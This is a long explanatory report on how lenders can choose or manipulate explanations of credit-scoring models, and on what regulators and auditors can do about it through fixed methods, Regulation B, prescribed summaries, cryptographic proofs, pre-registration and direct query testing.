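| Closest possible counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results all rely on the fact that a model of unlimited complexity can match the explanation on a tiny part of the space and still give any outputs for the sampled people. To match a gradient, for example, the model needs the right slope only in a region around the applicant too small to include anyone in the sample.

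SHAP is a harder case because it draws on the whole population, but its values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for real or invented people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If all features vary continuously, practically nobody in the sample shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore give the sampled people any scores and keep the applicant's SHAP values unchanged by adjusting scores elsewhere to restore the average.

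SHAP fails this test even for models that simply add up one curve per feature. In these models, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its contribution to the applicant's score minus its average contribution. But if the income curve can jump anywhere between €42,000 and €43,000, knowing its value at €42,000 reveals nothing about its value at €43,000.

SHAP can also be uninformative for a much simpler model if two features always move together. SHAP evaluates the model on feature combinations that no real applicant has, and the model's outputs for those combinations can change the SHAP values without changing any real decision. People who doctor models exploit the same weakness, but here it arises without tampering.

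The two exceptions work because each describes a whole region instead of a point. If an anchor always holds, the bank makes the same decision for everyone the anchor covers. If a counterfactual is the closest possible one, the bank refuses everyone who is closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. Neither search programs nor the Anchors method normally guarantees this.

### How quickly the score can change

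A small calculation shows why limits on complexity matter. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.5 and its slope in one feature is 2. If the model is linear, someone whose value for that feature is 0.1 higher must score 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the slope can itself change at a rate of at most β, an inequality in the proof by Günther and colleagues limits the difference from 0.7 to

(β/2) × distance² = (β/2) × 0.01.

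| Fastest change in slope (β) | Largest difference from 0.7 | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.695 to 0.705 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

At a rate of 100, the explanation is almost useless at this distance. If scores run from 0 to 1, it excludes only those below 0.2, and it no longer guarantees that a higher value of the feature raises the score. Much closer to the applicant, at a distance of 0.01, it still restricts the score to within 0.005 of 0.52, so it counts as informative even at this rate. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary but by no means sufficient condition for a useful explanation, and they leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to later work.

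The recipient can't do this calculation without a value for β, which bank letters don't include. Günther and colleagues suggest that the provider could supply one by stating a distance from the applicant within which the slope changes no faster than a given rate. They prove that this makes a gradient informative even if the recipient otherwise knows only that the model is smooth and has limited steepness.

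An applicant would have to trust the bank's figure. An auditor with query access could refute it by finding a sharp bend close to the applicant, although no finite number of queries can rule one out. Still, giving a false figure would be lying, which is riskier for the bank than selecting a convenient explanation.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when many different models predict about equally well, some simple ones will usually be among them. If so, a bank with many models that predict repayment about equally well is unlikely to need a complicated one. It could probably choose one simple enough for its explanations to rule out a good deal.

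### Combining several explanations

Suppose the public knows that the invented bank subtracts debts from income and compares the result with a pass mark, but doesn't know the pass mark or whether the bank penalises applicants from the district. The applicant learns from her letter that the smallest rise in income that would have been enough is €6,000. That rise would have brought her income minus debts to 38 (in thousands of euros), so the pass mark plus any penalty must equal 38. A second applicant, from outside the district, earns €35,000, owes €10,000 and learns that he needed another €5,000. Since no district penalty applies to him, the pass mark is 30, and the penalty is therefore 8. Both letters are true and neither mentions the postcode, but together they reveal the penalty.

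This works only because the applicants know the form of the model. If it could be arbitrarily complex, they could infer nothing from their two letters about how the bank treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues show that more letters would not help, because any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals is uninformative for complex models.

Anchors with exceptions can become informative if they overlap. Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly between €40,000 and €45,000. According to one letter, the bank refuses 90 per cent of applicants in this range, and according to another, it refuses half of those between €44,000 and €45,000. This top band contains a fifth of the applicants, so the half who are approved make up 10 per cent of the whole range. That accounts for all the approvals, so the bank must refuse everyone between €40,000 and €44,000.

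### Unlikely models and single cases

The theorems concern what a recipient can exclude with certainty, whereas evidence usually only makes some possibilities less likely. Suppose 95 per cent of the models banks use have slopes that change at a rate of at most 1, the rest can bend without limit, and both kinds are equally likely to produce the explanation in the example. A regulator can't exclude any score at a distance of 0.1, because the bank may be using one of the 5 per cent, but can be at least 95 per cent confident that the score there is between 0.695 and 0.705. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover conclusions based on high probability and leave them to future research.

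In a dispute, the regulator would need to justify the 95 per cent figure. The figure would have to hold for banks that discriminate, and such a bank might choose an irregular model because the model's explanations reveal so little.

The definition also leaves out some information about the applicant herself. Suppose she learns that the bank would have approved her at another address. This counterfactual describes one imaginary person, whom a random sample will almost never include, so under the definition it is uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex. But if the counterfactual is true, it rules out every model that does not use the postcode and proves that her address made a difference to the decision, however the bank treats everyone else.

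Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual can justify challenging a decision even when other counterfactuals are also true. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, the smallest change that would have been enough. He would also have been hired if he were white. They think Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race, since there is no neutral way to decide which change is smallest. The employer could have mentioned only his experience, but that would not make the counterfactual about race less true or relevant.

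None of the theorems depends on the provider's motives. Günther and colleagues assume that the provider computes every explanation exactly and reports it truthfully, so the same limits apply to a hospital that wants its doctors to understand a model, and the negative results give no reason to distrust banks in particular. The positive results depend on the same assumption, because an explanation that might be false rules out nothing with certainty, even if the model is simple.

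### An error somewhere nearby

An applicant may care less about how the model works than about whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four claims she might make, which they call levels of contestability. Suppose the bank's policy is to lend to anyone with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. The table starts with the strongest claim.

| Level | Claim | Evidence that can support it |
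|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid the loan. | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Given her true features, her chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. | Errors in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank's decision is wrong, by its own policy, for her or someone similar. | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
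| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar. | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the first two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition establishes only the lower two levels.

Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have accepted an applicant if her income had been €100 higher. She thinks such a small difference shouldn't matter. If she is right, the bank has misjudged either her or the hypothetical applicant with €100 more, but she can't tell which. Perhaps it should have refused them both. She may also be wrong, since a policy with a cut-off has to treat some very similar people differently.

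In the earlier LIME example, the explanation gave a positive weight to the size of the loan. The proof requires the LIME formula's average squared error in matching the model to be smaller than the variance that the suspicious weight produces on its own. If the weight is 0.02 per €1,000 and the sampled loans have a standard deviation of €5,000, this variance is (0.02 × 5)² = 0.01, so the formula's typical error has to be less than 10 percentage points. Even if it is, the model may only have estimated a 50 per cent chance of repayment for someone whose true chance is 40 per cent, and the bank should refuse that person either way.

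An anchor can establish slightly more. Suppose that, according to the anchor, the bank refuses 95 per cent of the people who meet certain conditions, and the applicant knows of other conditions that should guarantee a loan. If more than 5 per cent of the people sampled around her meet both sets of conditions, the bank must be wrongly refusing some of them, though not necessarily her.

Disagreement among models can support the stronger claim of epistemic contestability. Suppose the bank's training procedure could have produced many equally good models, of which 30 per cent would approve the applicant and 70 per cent would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 per cent of the models are wrong about her. That figure describes the procedure as a whole, not the chance that her own refusal is wrong. It also applies only if the bank's model is a random draw from the procedure, not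 if the bank picked one that suited it.

An explanation can occasionally show that a decision rests on a mistake. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If a counterfactual gives the ratio she would have needed, and she works out that hers is already lower, the bank must have used wrong data or a wrong formula. But they point out that the bank could reveal such errors more reliably by letting her check her file.

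Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank and the applicant both want correct decisions, and they leave adversarial settings for future work. They also leave out ethical objections such as discrimination, so the applicant's complaint about her postcode doesn't fit any of the four levels. She may still have grounds to object to the penalty even if people in her district default more often and the model is perfectly accurate. An explanation that reveals the penalty supports her complaint without showing any error in the model.

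### Features that every accurate model needs

A bank can also influence its explanations by choosing a convenient model, but if it wants accurate predictions, it may not be able to avoid relying on certain features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, provide a way to find out which. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they give each person the value of another person chosen at random and leave the rest of the file unchanged. Then

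model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error with the original data.

A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues then consider every model of a given type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among these models.

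Suppose the reference model misjudges 20 per cent of loan applicants and ε is 2 percentage points. Among models of the same type that misjudge at most 22 per cent, reliance on income might range from 1.3 to 1.9, and reliance on the postcode from 1.0 to 1.4. All of these models rely on income, so if a bank denies using income, its statement is false, or its model is less accurate or of a different type. Some of them ignore the postcode, so a bank that denies using the postcode could be telling the truth. But the bank cannot defend a postcode penalty by claiming that accurate lending is impossible without one.

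Fisher and colleagues also used the method to study COMPAS, the proprietary program that produced the risk scores in the Broward County data. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they considered a broad class of models that predict its scores fairly accurately, and calculated how much these models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in the class relies on these features exactly as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot check directly.

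A single feature's minimum can be misleading when another feature carries much the same information. In a comparison of near-optimal models, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found that one feature replaced another with a similar importance score, apparently because the two were almost interchangeable. Each may then have a minimum close to 1 even if every accurate model needs one of them. A bank could, for example, replace the postcode with the location of the applicant's nearest branch. Fisher and colleagues' measure also works for groups of features, so an auditor could scramble both together.

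The range also depends on which other features the models can use. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, studied a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. When the models could use only the share of a person's credit accounts with an outstanding balance, this feature was clearly important. Once they could use more features, its importance was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while an external estimate of the person's credit risk remained important. Their method can widen the range to allow for unrecorded features, but the analyst has to decide how much these might matter, and a bank would probably disagree with its critics about that.

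The range can also be hard to calculate. Doing so for neural networks was still an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote. Donnelly and colleagues list later methods for finding near-optimal decision trees, risk scores and additive models.

Model class reliance measures how much a feature matters to accuracy across all applicants. It limits what a bank can achieve by choosing a different model, but the bank can still choose an explanation of a single refusal that gives the feature little or no weight, as the invented bank did when it compared the applicant only with her neighbours. However, if every accurate model relies on a feature and the bank's letters never mention it, an auditor has good reason to ask about it.

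## What changes if the regulator fixes the method in advance?

An auditor who asks about a missing postcode is still reacting to explanations that the bank chose. A regulator could take away much of that choice by announcing in advance how banks must compute their explanations. Bordt and colleagues identified four choices, and how far this helps depends on which of them a rule can settle.

### What a rule can settle

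A regulator can settle the choice of method by naming one, but must name it precisely. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, compares counterfactual explanations from several programs, including four versions of one program, for a single refusal in a dataset of Australian credit applications. One program found no explanation, and the others produced eight, all different. A rule that required only "a counterfactual explanation" would let the bank choose among them. The rule would have to name the program, or define the explanation as the smallest change under a stated measure of distance.

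The rule also has to cover the parameters, such as the number of imaginary applicants LIME draws. Some programs let the user list the features that a counterfactual may change, and if the list omits sensitive attributes, no counterfactual will mention them. The rule must also control the random draw, because LIME's results vary from run to run and a provider could otherwise repeat the run until it gets an explanation it likes.

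Reference data are easier to prescribe. The invented bank reduced the postcode's share to zero by comparing its applicant only with her neighbours. A rule requiring a comparison with all of last year's applicants would have prevented this, but somebody would still have to check that the bank had included them all.

The model is the only choice that a rule can't fully settle. The regulator can require the bank to explain the model it actually uses, and can limit the model's complexity, which also makes explanations more informative. But many equally accurate models will remain, and the regulator can't pick one without taking over part of the bank's business. The bank can still look for a model whose prescribed explanations make the bank look good.

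### Regulation B

US credit law already contains a loose rule of this kind. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal agency in charge of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two ways to find those reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors on which she falls furthest short become the reasons. The average is taken over either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

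The table shows both comparisons for the invented bank's applicant, assuming that people who only just pass earn €44,000 and owe €12,000 on average, and that one in eight lives in the penalised district.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42 | 50 | 8 | 44 | 2 |
| Debts | −10 | −6 | 4 | −12 | none |
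| Postcode | −8 | −2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |

If she is compared with all applicants, her income is the main reason and her postcode comes second. If she is compared with people who just pass, her postcode is by far the main reason and her debts are not a reason. Lenders may use either comparison, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. The bank keeps some choice, but it could not defend the comparison with her neighbours, which gives a result unlike either column.

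The commentary doesn't set how many reasons a lender must give, but it forbids leaving out a principal one and states that more than four are unlikely to help. If the bank compared the applicant with everyone and gave only one reason, it would name her income, where she fell 8 points short. It would then have to argue that her 6-point shortfall on another factor was not a principal reason. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

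Both comparisons assume a scorecard on which each factor earns its own points. In a boosted tree, the effect of someone's debts may depend on their income, so the model has no separate score for debts. SHAP could compute one. For the invented bank's formula, the SHAP values relative to all applicants are exactly the same size as the shortfalls in the table: 8, 4 and 6. But a more complicated model has no scorecard to compare SHAP's results with, so nobody could judge whether they are "substantially similar", and the lender regains much of its discretion.

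These provisions survived a recent overhaul. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the selection of reasons. One change does affect what an applicant can do with a reason, because it removes the "effects test", which allowed challenges to practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group much more than another. An applicant who discovers the postcode penalty may now need to show more than its unequal effect to complain under Regulation B. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

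Regulation B also does little to help anyone verify the reasons. In a survey of disclosure rules, Chou and colleagues list it among those that guarantee only documentation, with no right to query the model or see its code.

### Regulating through a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator that prescribes both how to compute the explanation and what it must show. The regulator cannot take in the lender's whole model, so it summarizes it with a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. It announces in advance which variables the regression will use and what weights they must have. The lender then makes its model as accurate as it can while matching those weights.

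Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will choose

f(x) = β · x_S + r(x)

where x_S stands for the summary variables and β for their prescribed weights. The remainder r(x) is everything in the lender's own preferred model that the summary does not capture. The regulator controls β completely and r(x) not at all.

In the invented bank's district, the average score is 27, and everywhere else it is 47. Of the 20-point difference, 8 points come from the postcode penalty and 12 from people's incomes and debts. Suppose the regulator uses this difference as its summary and requires it to be 12. A bank that cares only about accuracy will comply by dropping the penalty. If the summary covered only income, the regulator could change how much income counts, but the 8-point penalty would stay in the formula.

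The regulator should therefore choose variables that show where its aims and the lender's diverge, even if other variables describe the model better overall. Blattner and colleagues also derive a condition for when to allow complex models. The regulator does better with a complex model and a prescribed summary than with a simple model if a few variables can describe the difference between the lender's ideal model and the regulator's more accurately than they can describe the regulator's ideal model itself.

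### A test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on the files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. A simulated lender trained a boosted tree on over 200,000 of these files, using 518 features, to predict who would repay. It approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. The simulated regulator's goal was to reduce differences between minority applicants and others, and it could prescribe the weights of five variables.

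The general summary used the variables that best predicted repayment, mostly records of late payments and debt collection. The targeted summary used the variables, such as average card limit, that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority. The table shows results for people whose files the lender had not used in training. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Restriction on the lender | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
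|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| General summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Targeted summary | less than 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Either summary reduced the approval gap more than a simple model did, with less loss of accuracy. But the paper's introduction understates the effect of simple models. It reports that they reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, whereas in the results the gap falls to 1.8 or 1.0 points, depending on who chooses the model.

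Under the targeted summary, approval rates were equal but average predicted repayment still differed by 4 points, so an approval gap could reappear at another pass mark. The restriction also hurt the lender. Its model had an error of 0.1031, which made it no more accurate by this measure than a logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score.

In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession. The general and targeted summaries performed almost equally well, because the features that predicted repayment overall also helped identify the borrowers who concerned the regulator. Targeting helps most when the regulator's concern has little to do with what drives the model's predictions.

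All these results assume that the summary is true. The prescribed weights apply to the model the lender actually uses, so the lender cannot submit one model and use another. The results also assume that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does. In the credit test, the regulator derives the prescribed weights from its own ideal model, trained on the same files, which few real regulators could do. Finally, the results assume that the lender wants only accurate predictions, so it has no motive to rebuild in r(x) what the regulator removed through β.

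If the assumptions hold, the summary is strong evidence. A bank with the postcode penalty would have to report a difference of 20 points, unless it offset the penalty elsewhere, so a report of 12 would have a likelihood ratio far below 1. But the regulator needs a way to verify the reported figure.

### Proving that the bank followed the rule

Banks treat their models as trade secrets, and an applicant can't inspect a bank's computers. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a cryptographic solution, which they present as a response to the critique by Bordt and colleagues.

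Before it handles any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string of characters computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the bank can't later find different parameters that match it. The model's architecture is public. The settings of LIME, the explanation method, are either public or part of the commitment.

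Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In this case, the statement is that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model with the agreed settings. A bank that cheated would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passed.

Yadav and colleagues also prevent the bank from rerunning LIME until it likes the result. The bank commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another with her application, and a fixed formula uses both to generate LIME's imaginary applicants, so neither side can control which ones it generates.

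To save computation, the proof checks the linear formula the bank proposes instead of repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting one. A separate calculation gives a lower limit on the error of any such formula. If the proposed formula's error is within a small tolerance of that limit, the formula is close enough to the best one, however the bank found it.

The table gives average costs for small neural networks. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME for applicants far from the line between approval and refusal. Everyone similar to such an applicant gets the same decision, so ordinary LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME first finds a nearby point where the decision changes, then explains the model there.

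| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of ordinary LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes per refusal, a bank that refused 10,000 people a month would need about 195 hours, or eight days, on a single server like the one in the tests. That is manageable, but the test models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, where a bank's model might have hundreds. Converting the networks to a form suitable for the proofs also reduced their accuracy by about 1 per cent.

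With such a proof, an applicant who has only a single letter doesn't have to find other applicants and compare explanations. She can also rule out that the bank explained a different model or changed the settings for her case.

She can't rule out that the committed model was itself doctored. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. The proof would then correctly certify what LIME found in that model. As a remedy, they point to a different kind of proof, which shows that the model came from a stated training procedure. Chou and colleagues are less hopeful about such proofs, because the developer supplies the training data and can engineer that instead.

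### Registering the search for a model

Chou and colleagues distinguish two ways a firm can obtain a convenient model. It can edit a trained model's parameters directly, or train many plausible models and keep the one that suits it. On four public datasets, they found that editing could reverse almost any individual decision, while choosing among models whose error was within 1 per cent of the reference model's could reverse between 4.6 and 48.5 per cent of decisions. The table shows what an auditor would catch at each level of disclosure.

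| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus query access | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a pre-registered search plan | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who can only query the model can't tell whether the firm altered it or selected it from several, because the firm really does use the model that answers the queries. With the training data and code, the auditor can find the original model and see that someone changed it. If the firm instead selected the model, the same materials reproduce it exactly but don't show how many others the firm trained and discarded.

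Pre-registration closes this gap. Before training starts, the firm files a plan listing the types of model it will train and the settings it will use. The auditor can later check that the model in use came from that search. The plan should also state how the firm will choose the final model, since an ordinary search can produce many candidates. In the experiments, the search that represented an honest analyst covered about 600.

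Registering a plan in advance constrains a bank less than it constrains a drug company. A trial's results don't exist when the company registers its analysis, but a bank already has its loan records. It could privately try different plans and register only one that leads to the model it wants. A regulator could make this harder by supplying the random seeds and the split between training and test data after the bank has registered its plan. ExpProof relies on the same order, with the applicant contributing her random number after the bank has committed to its own.

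Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. Banks keep updating their models and may change what the models predict, so a pre-registered plan soon goes out of date. Chou and colleagues suggest that banks keep dated versions of their models, so that a dispute concerns the model used for the decision and not a later replacement. A published commitment to each version would make that record hard to alter.

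Other steps can narrow the choice of model without a registered plan. When Chou and colleagues required candidate models to do well on several performance metrics instead of one, the share of decisions that the choice of model could reverse fell by roughly a quarter to two fifths. They also recommend standard public models, which leave a firm fewer settings to adjust.

No regulator seems to have required a plan. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from insurance to sentencing. Every field required some documentation, but none required pre-registration, which some researchers do voluntarily.

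### A known method is a known target

A regulator that announces its method also tells dishonest banks which method they have to fool. Researchers who hid their models' use of race or sex from LIME and SHAP designed those models specifically for those tools. Prescribed summaries have a similar weakness because they constrain averages. The average difference between two groups can meet the rule even if the bank treats some members of one group, such as those close to the pass mark, much worse than the average suggests.

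How much a fixed method helps depends on how many firms would switch to another form of manipulation. In the example with 1,000 firms, suppose that 100 of the 200 discriminating firms manipulate their explanations, 60 through the method, the settings or the reference data and 40 through the model. If fixing the method leads all 60 to stop manipulating, the chance that a firm with a clean explanation discriminates falls from 12.6 to 6.9 per cent. If all 60 manipulate the model instead, the chance stays at 12.6 per cent.

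Some of those who would have manipulated an explanation by changing a setting would probably give up, since doctoring a model takes far more work. But choosing a model that gives convenient explanations is still easy, so a rule about explanations is likely to lose much of its effect unless another rule covers the search for a model.

Keeping the method secret would work only briefly, since banks would learn it from the first few audits. Applicants also couldn't tell whether their own bank had complied. The regulator might do better to publish a list of methods and draw one at random for each audit, after the bank has committed to its model. The bank would then have to prepare for every method on the list. LIME and SHAP fail in different ways, so a model that fools both should be harder to build than one that fools only one.

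A common method also helps detect manipulation. If every bank computes the same summary on comparable data, the regulator can learn what honest results normally look like and investigate banks whose results differ. FRAUD-Detect lacked such a baseline, which was a serious problem because its normal readings varied greatly between datasets.

### Fixing the wrong method

A regulator can also choose badly, and rules take a long time to change. In the credit test, choosing the general summary instead of the targeted one left a small approval gap of 0.9 points. Requiring SHAP values for models of unlimited complexity could do much worse. Günther and colleagues proved that such values need not reveal anything about how the model treats other people, even if the bank computes them perfectly. Regulation B reduces this risk by accepting any method with similar results, but that gives lenders back some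 of their choice of method.

A cryptographic proof doesn't make a poor explanation method more accurate. If LIME's formula fits the model badly around a particular applicant, the proof still certifies that the bank computed the formula correctly. She may take the certificate as a sign that the reason is sound, though it covers only the computation. Yadav and colleagues say that explanations also need to be faithful, stable and resistant to attack. Requiring the bank to prove the explanation's fidelity as well would be an improvement. In their tests, they measured fidelity by sampling 1,000 points around an applicant and counting how often LIME's formula agreed with the model. A future version of the proof could cover this check with some extra computation.

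Goethals and colleagues are more concerned with who chooses the method. They want governments and policymakers to agree on a framework, and to give the people affected by the decisions a say, instead of leaving the choice to providers. They expect no single method to be best everywhere, so the framework would specify which method to use in each situation. Independent auditors would check the models, the explanations and the decisions.

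Agreement will take time, so Goethals and colleagues propose that the law should meanwhile require providers to disclose their method and settings in full. The hypothetical bank would then have to tell its applicant that it had compared her only with her neighbours, so her adviser would at least know what to question. Disclosure would make it harder for the bank to switch methods from one customer to the next, though the bank could still choose a convenient method at the outset.

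For high-stakes decisions, Goethals and colleagues also want more attention to white-box models, whose workings people can read directly. These models seem to lose a lot of accuracy in the credit test, but the simple models tested there could use only five variables. A linear model with all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted tree's 0.0934. An auditor can look up any of its 518 weights, though nobody can take them all in at once, and Regulation B's two comparisons would work on such a model without SHAP.

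## If the auditor can test decisions directly, what does an explanation add?

An auditor who can see a model's weights has little use for explanations of it. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are also "useless" to an auditor who can only query the model, because the queries needed to check a bank's explanations could instead test its decisions for discrimination directly.

They think access to the code and training data wouldn't change this. The auditor could then rule out tampering by confirming that the bank had run a standard method with sensible settings, but still couldn't say that the bank had picked the correct explanation.

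The argument is about explanations supplied by the provider. Bordt and colleagues grant that an auditor's own tests may look much like explanation methods, but say the difference that matters is who designs and runs them. For example, an auditor who changes the postcode on an application and resubmits it is testing the model directly, and the result is also a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an auditor can learn from queries, since queries may not reveal every legally relevant property.

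### How many queries an explanation saves

One reply is that explanations reduce the amount of testing needed. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates by how much. In its framework, an auditor wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as the postcode. The auditor knows the type of model but not its parameters, and can submit any made-up applicant. The provider returns a decision and an explanation of an agreed kind, and the framework assumes both are truthful.

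The model counts as sensitive to the feature if at least one pair of applicants who differ only in that feature get different decisions. The auditor must never flag a model that has no such pairs. If more than a share ε of all pairs get different decisions, the auditor must flag the model with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs. This takes about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs, or 300 for a share of 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). The table compares this with the worst case for three kinds of explanation, leaving out constant factors. In the table, d is the number of features and c depends only on d.

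| Type of model | Explanation | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) |
| Linear | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Anchor | d × ln(2c/ε) |
| Decision tree | The path through the tree | The number of nodes in the tree |

The counterfactual does so well because of simple geometry. A linear model approves an applicant x if w·x + b is positive, where w is the list of weights, so the border between refusals and approvals is flat. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface is at right angles to it, and for this border that is the direction of w. The nearest point on the border is x − λw, where

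λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖².

The difference between the applicant and the nearest counterfactual is therefore a multiple of the weights. If the counterfactual moves the applicant by (0.3, 0, 0.4), the weights are in the ratio 3 : 0 : 4, so the second feature has no weight.

The counterfactual also reveals a point on the border. If the applicant started at (1, 1, 1), the border passes through (1.3, 1, 1.4), where 3 × 1.3 + 4 × 1.4 = 9.5, so the model approves everyone for whom three times the first feature plus four times the third exceeds 9.5. A single answer has revealed the whole decision rule, which is a problem for a bank that treats its model as a trade secret. Yadav and colleagues recognise this and suggest using cryptographic proofs to avoid it.

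The result also assumes that every feature can take any value. For the invented bank's applicant, the nearest counterfactual would be €91 more income, €91 less debt and 73 per cent less residence in the penalised district. That is useless as advice, but it exposes the penalty. If an address can only be inside or outside the district, the nearest counterfactual depends on the units. With money in thousands of euros, moving house is a change of 1, while the smallest change in income and debts (€3,000 each) has a length of 4.2, so the nearest counterfactual is a new address. With money in tens of thousands, the financial change has a length of 0.42, so it is the nearest. An auditor applying the one-query rule would then wrongly conclude that the postcode has no weight.

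### Anchors and decision paths

If an anchor has no exceptions, the auditor knows the bank's decision for every hypothetical applicant in its region without testing them. In the worst case, though, a truthful anchor covers only people whose features are all the applicant's multiplied by the same positive number. A linear model whose decision boundary passes through the origin treats all these people alike anyway, so the auditor learns nothing new.

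Ordinary anchors did much better in experiments. Yadav and colleagues drew up to 30 extra examples from each anchor, using boxes of a fixed size around the applicant. On the Adult Income dataset, the auditor then estimated the model's weights more accurately than without anchors, with fewer than half as many queries.

For decision trees, the explanation lists the conditions the tree checked to reach its decision. The auditor looks for the suspect feature in the list and, if it isn't there, changes one of the applicant's other features to reach a different branch. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs, with gender or sex as the suspect feature.

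| Dataset | Depth of tree | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult Income | 12 | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult Income | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit Default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default | 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit Default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the value of explanations. The auditor with paths stops as soon as the feature appears in one, whereas random testing continues until changing the feature changes a decision. A tree can split on sex and then reach the same decision either way, so finding the feature in a path doesn't prove that it affects decisions. A path is also a piece of the model itself, so a provider that hands over paths discloses far more than a bank that sends out LIME weights.

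### If the explanations may be false

Yadav and colleagues consider what happens when the provider lies. If it uses a different model to answer every query, they see no way for the auditor to notice, and suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party who would answer the queries instead. A provider might also give true decisions with false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions.

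The auditor can check an anchor by sampling people from its region, but measuring the anchor's accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 samples. Testing the feature directly would have taken 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the provider is likely to lie, the auditor should do without anchors. On anchors, they therefore agree with Bordt and colleagues.

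An auditor can check with a single query whether the changed applicant in a counterfactual gets the loan, but it is much harder to confirm that no closer change would have worked. The invented bank could offer its applicant the usual €6,000 of extra income and call it the nearest counterfactual. An auditor who believed this would see that only income had changed and conclude that the postcode had no weight.

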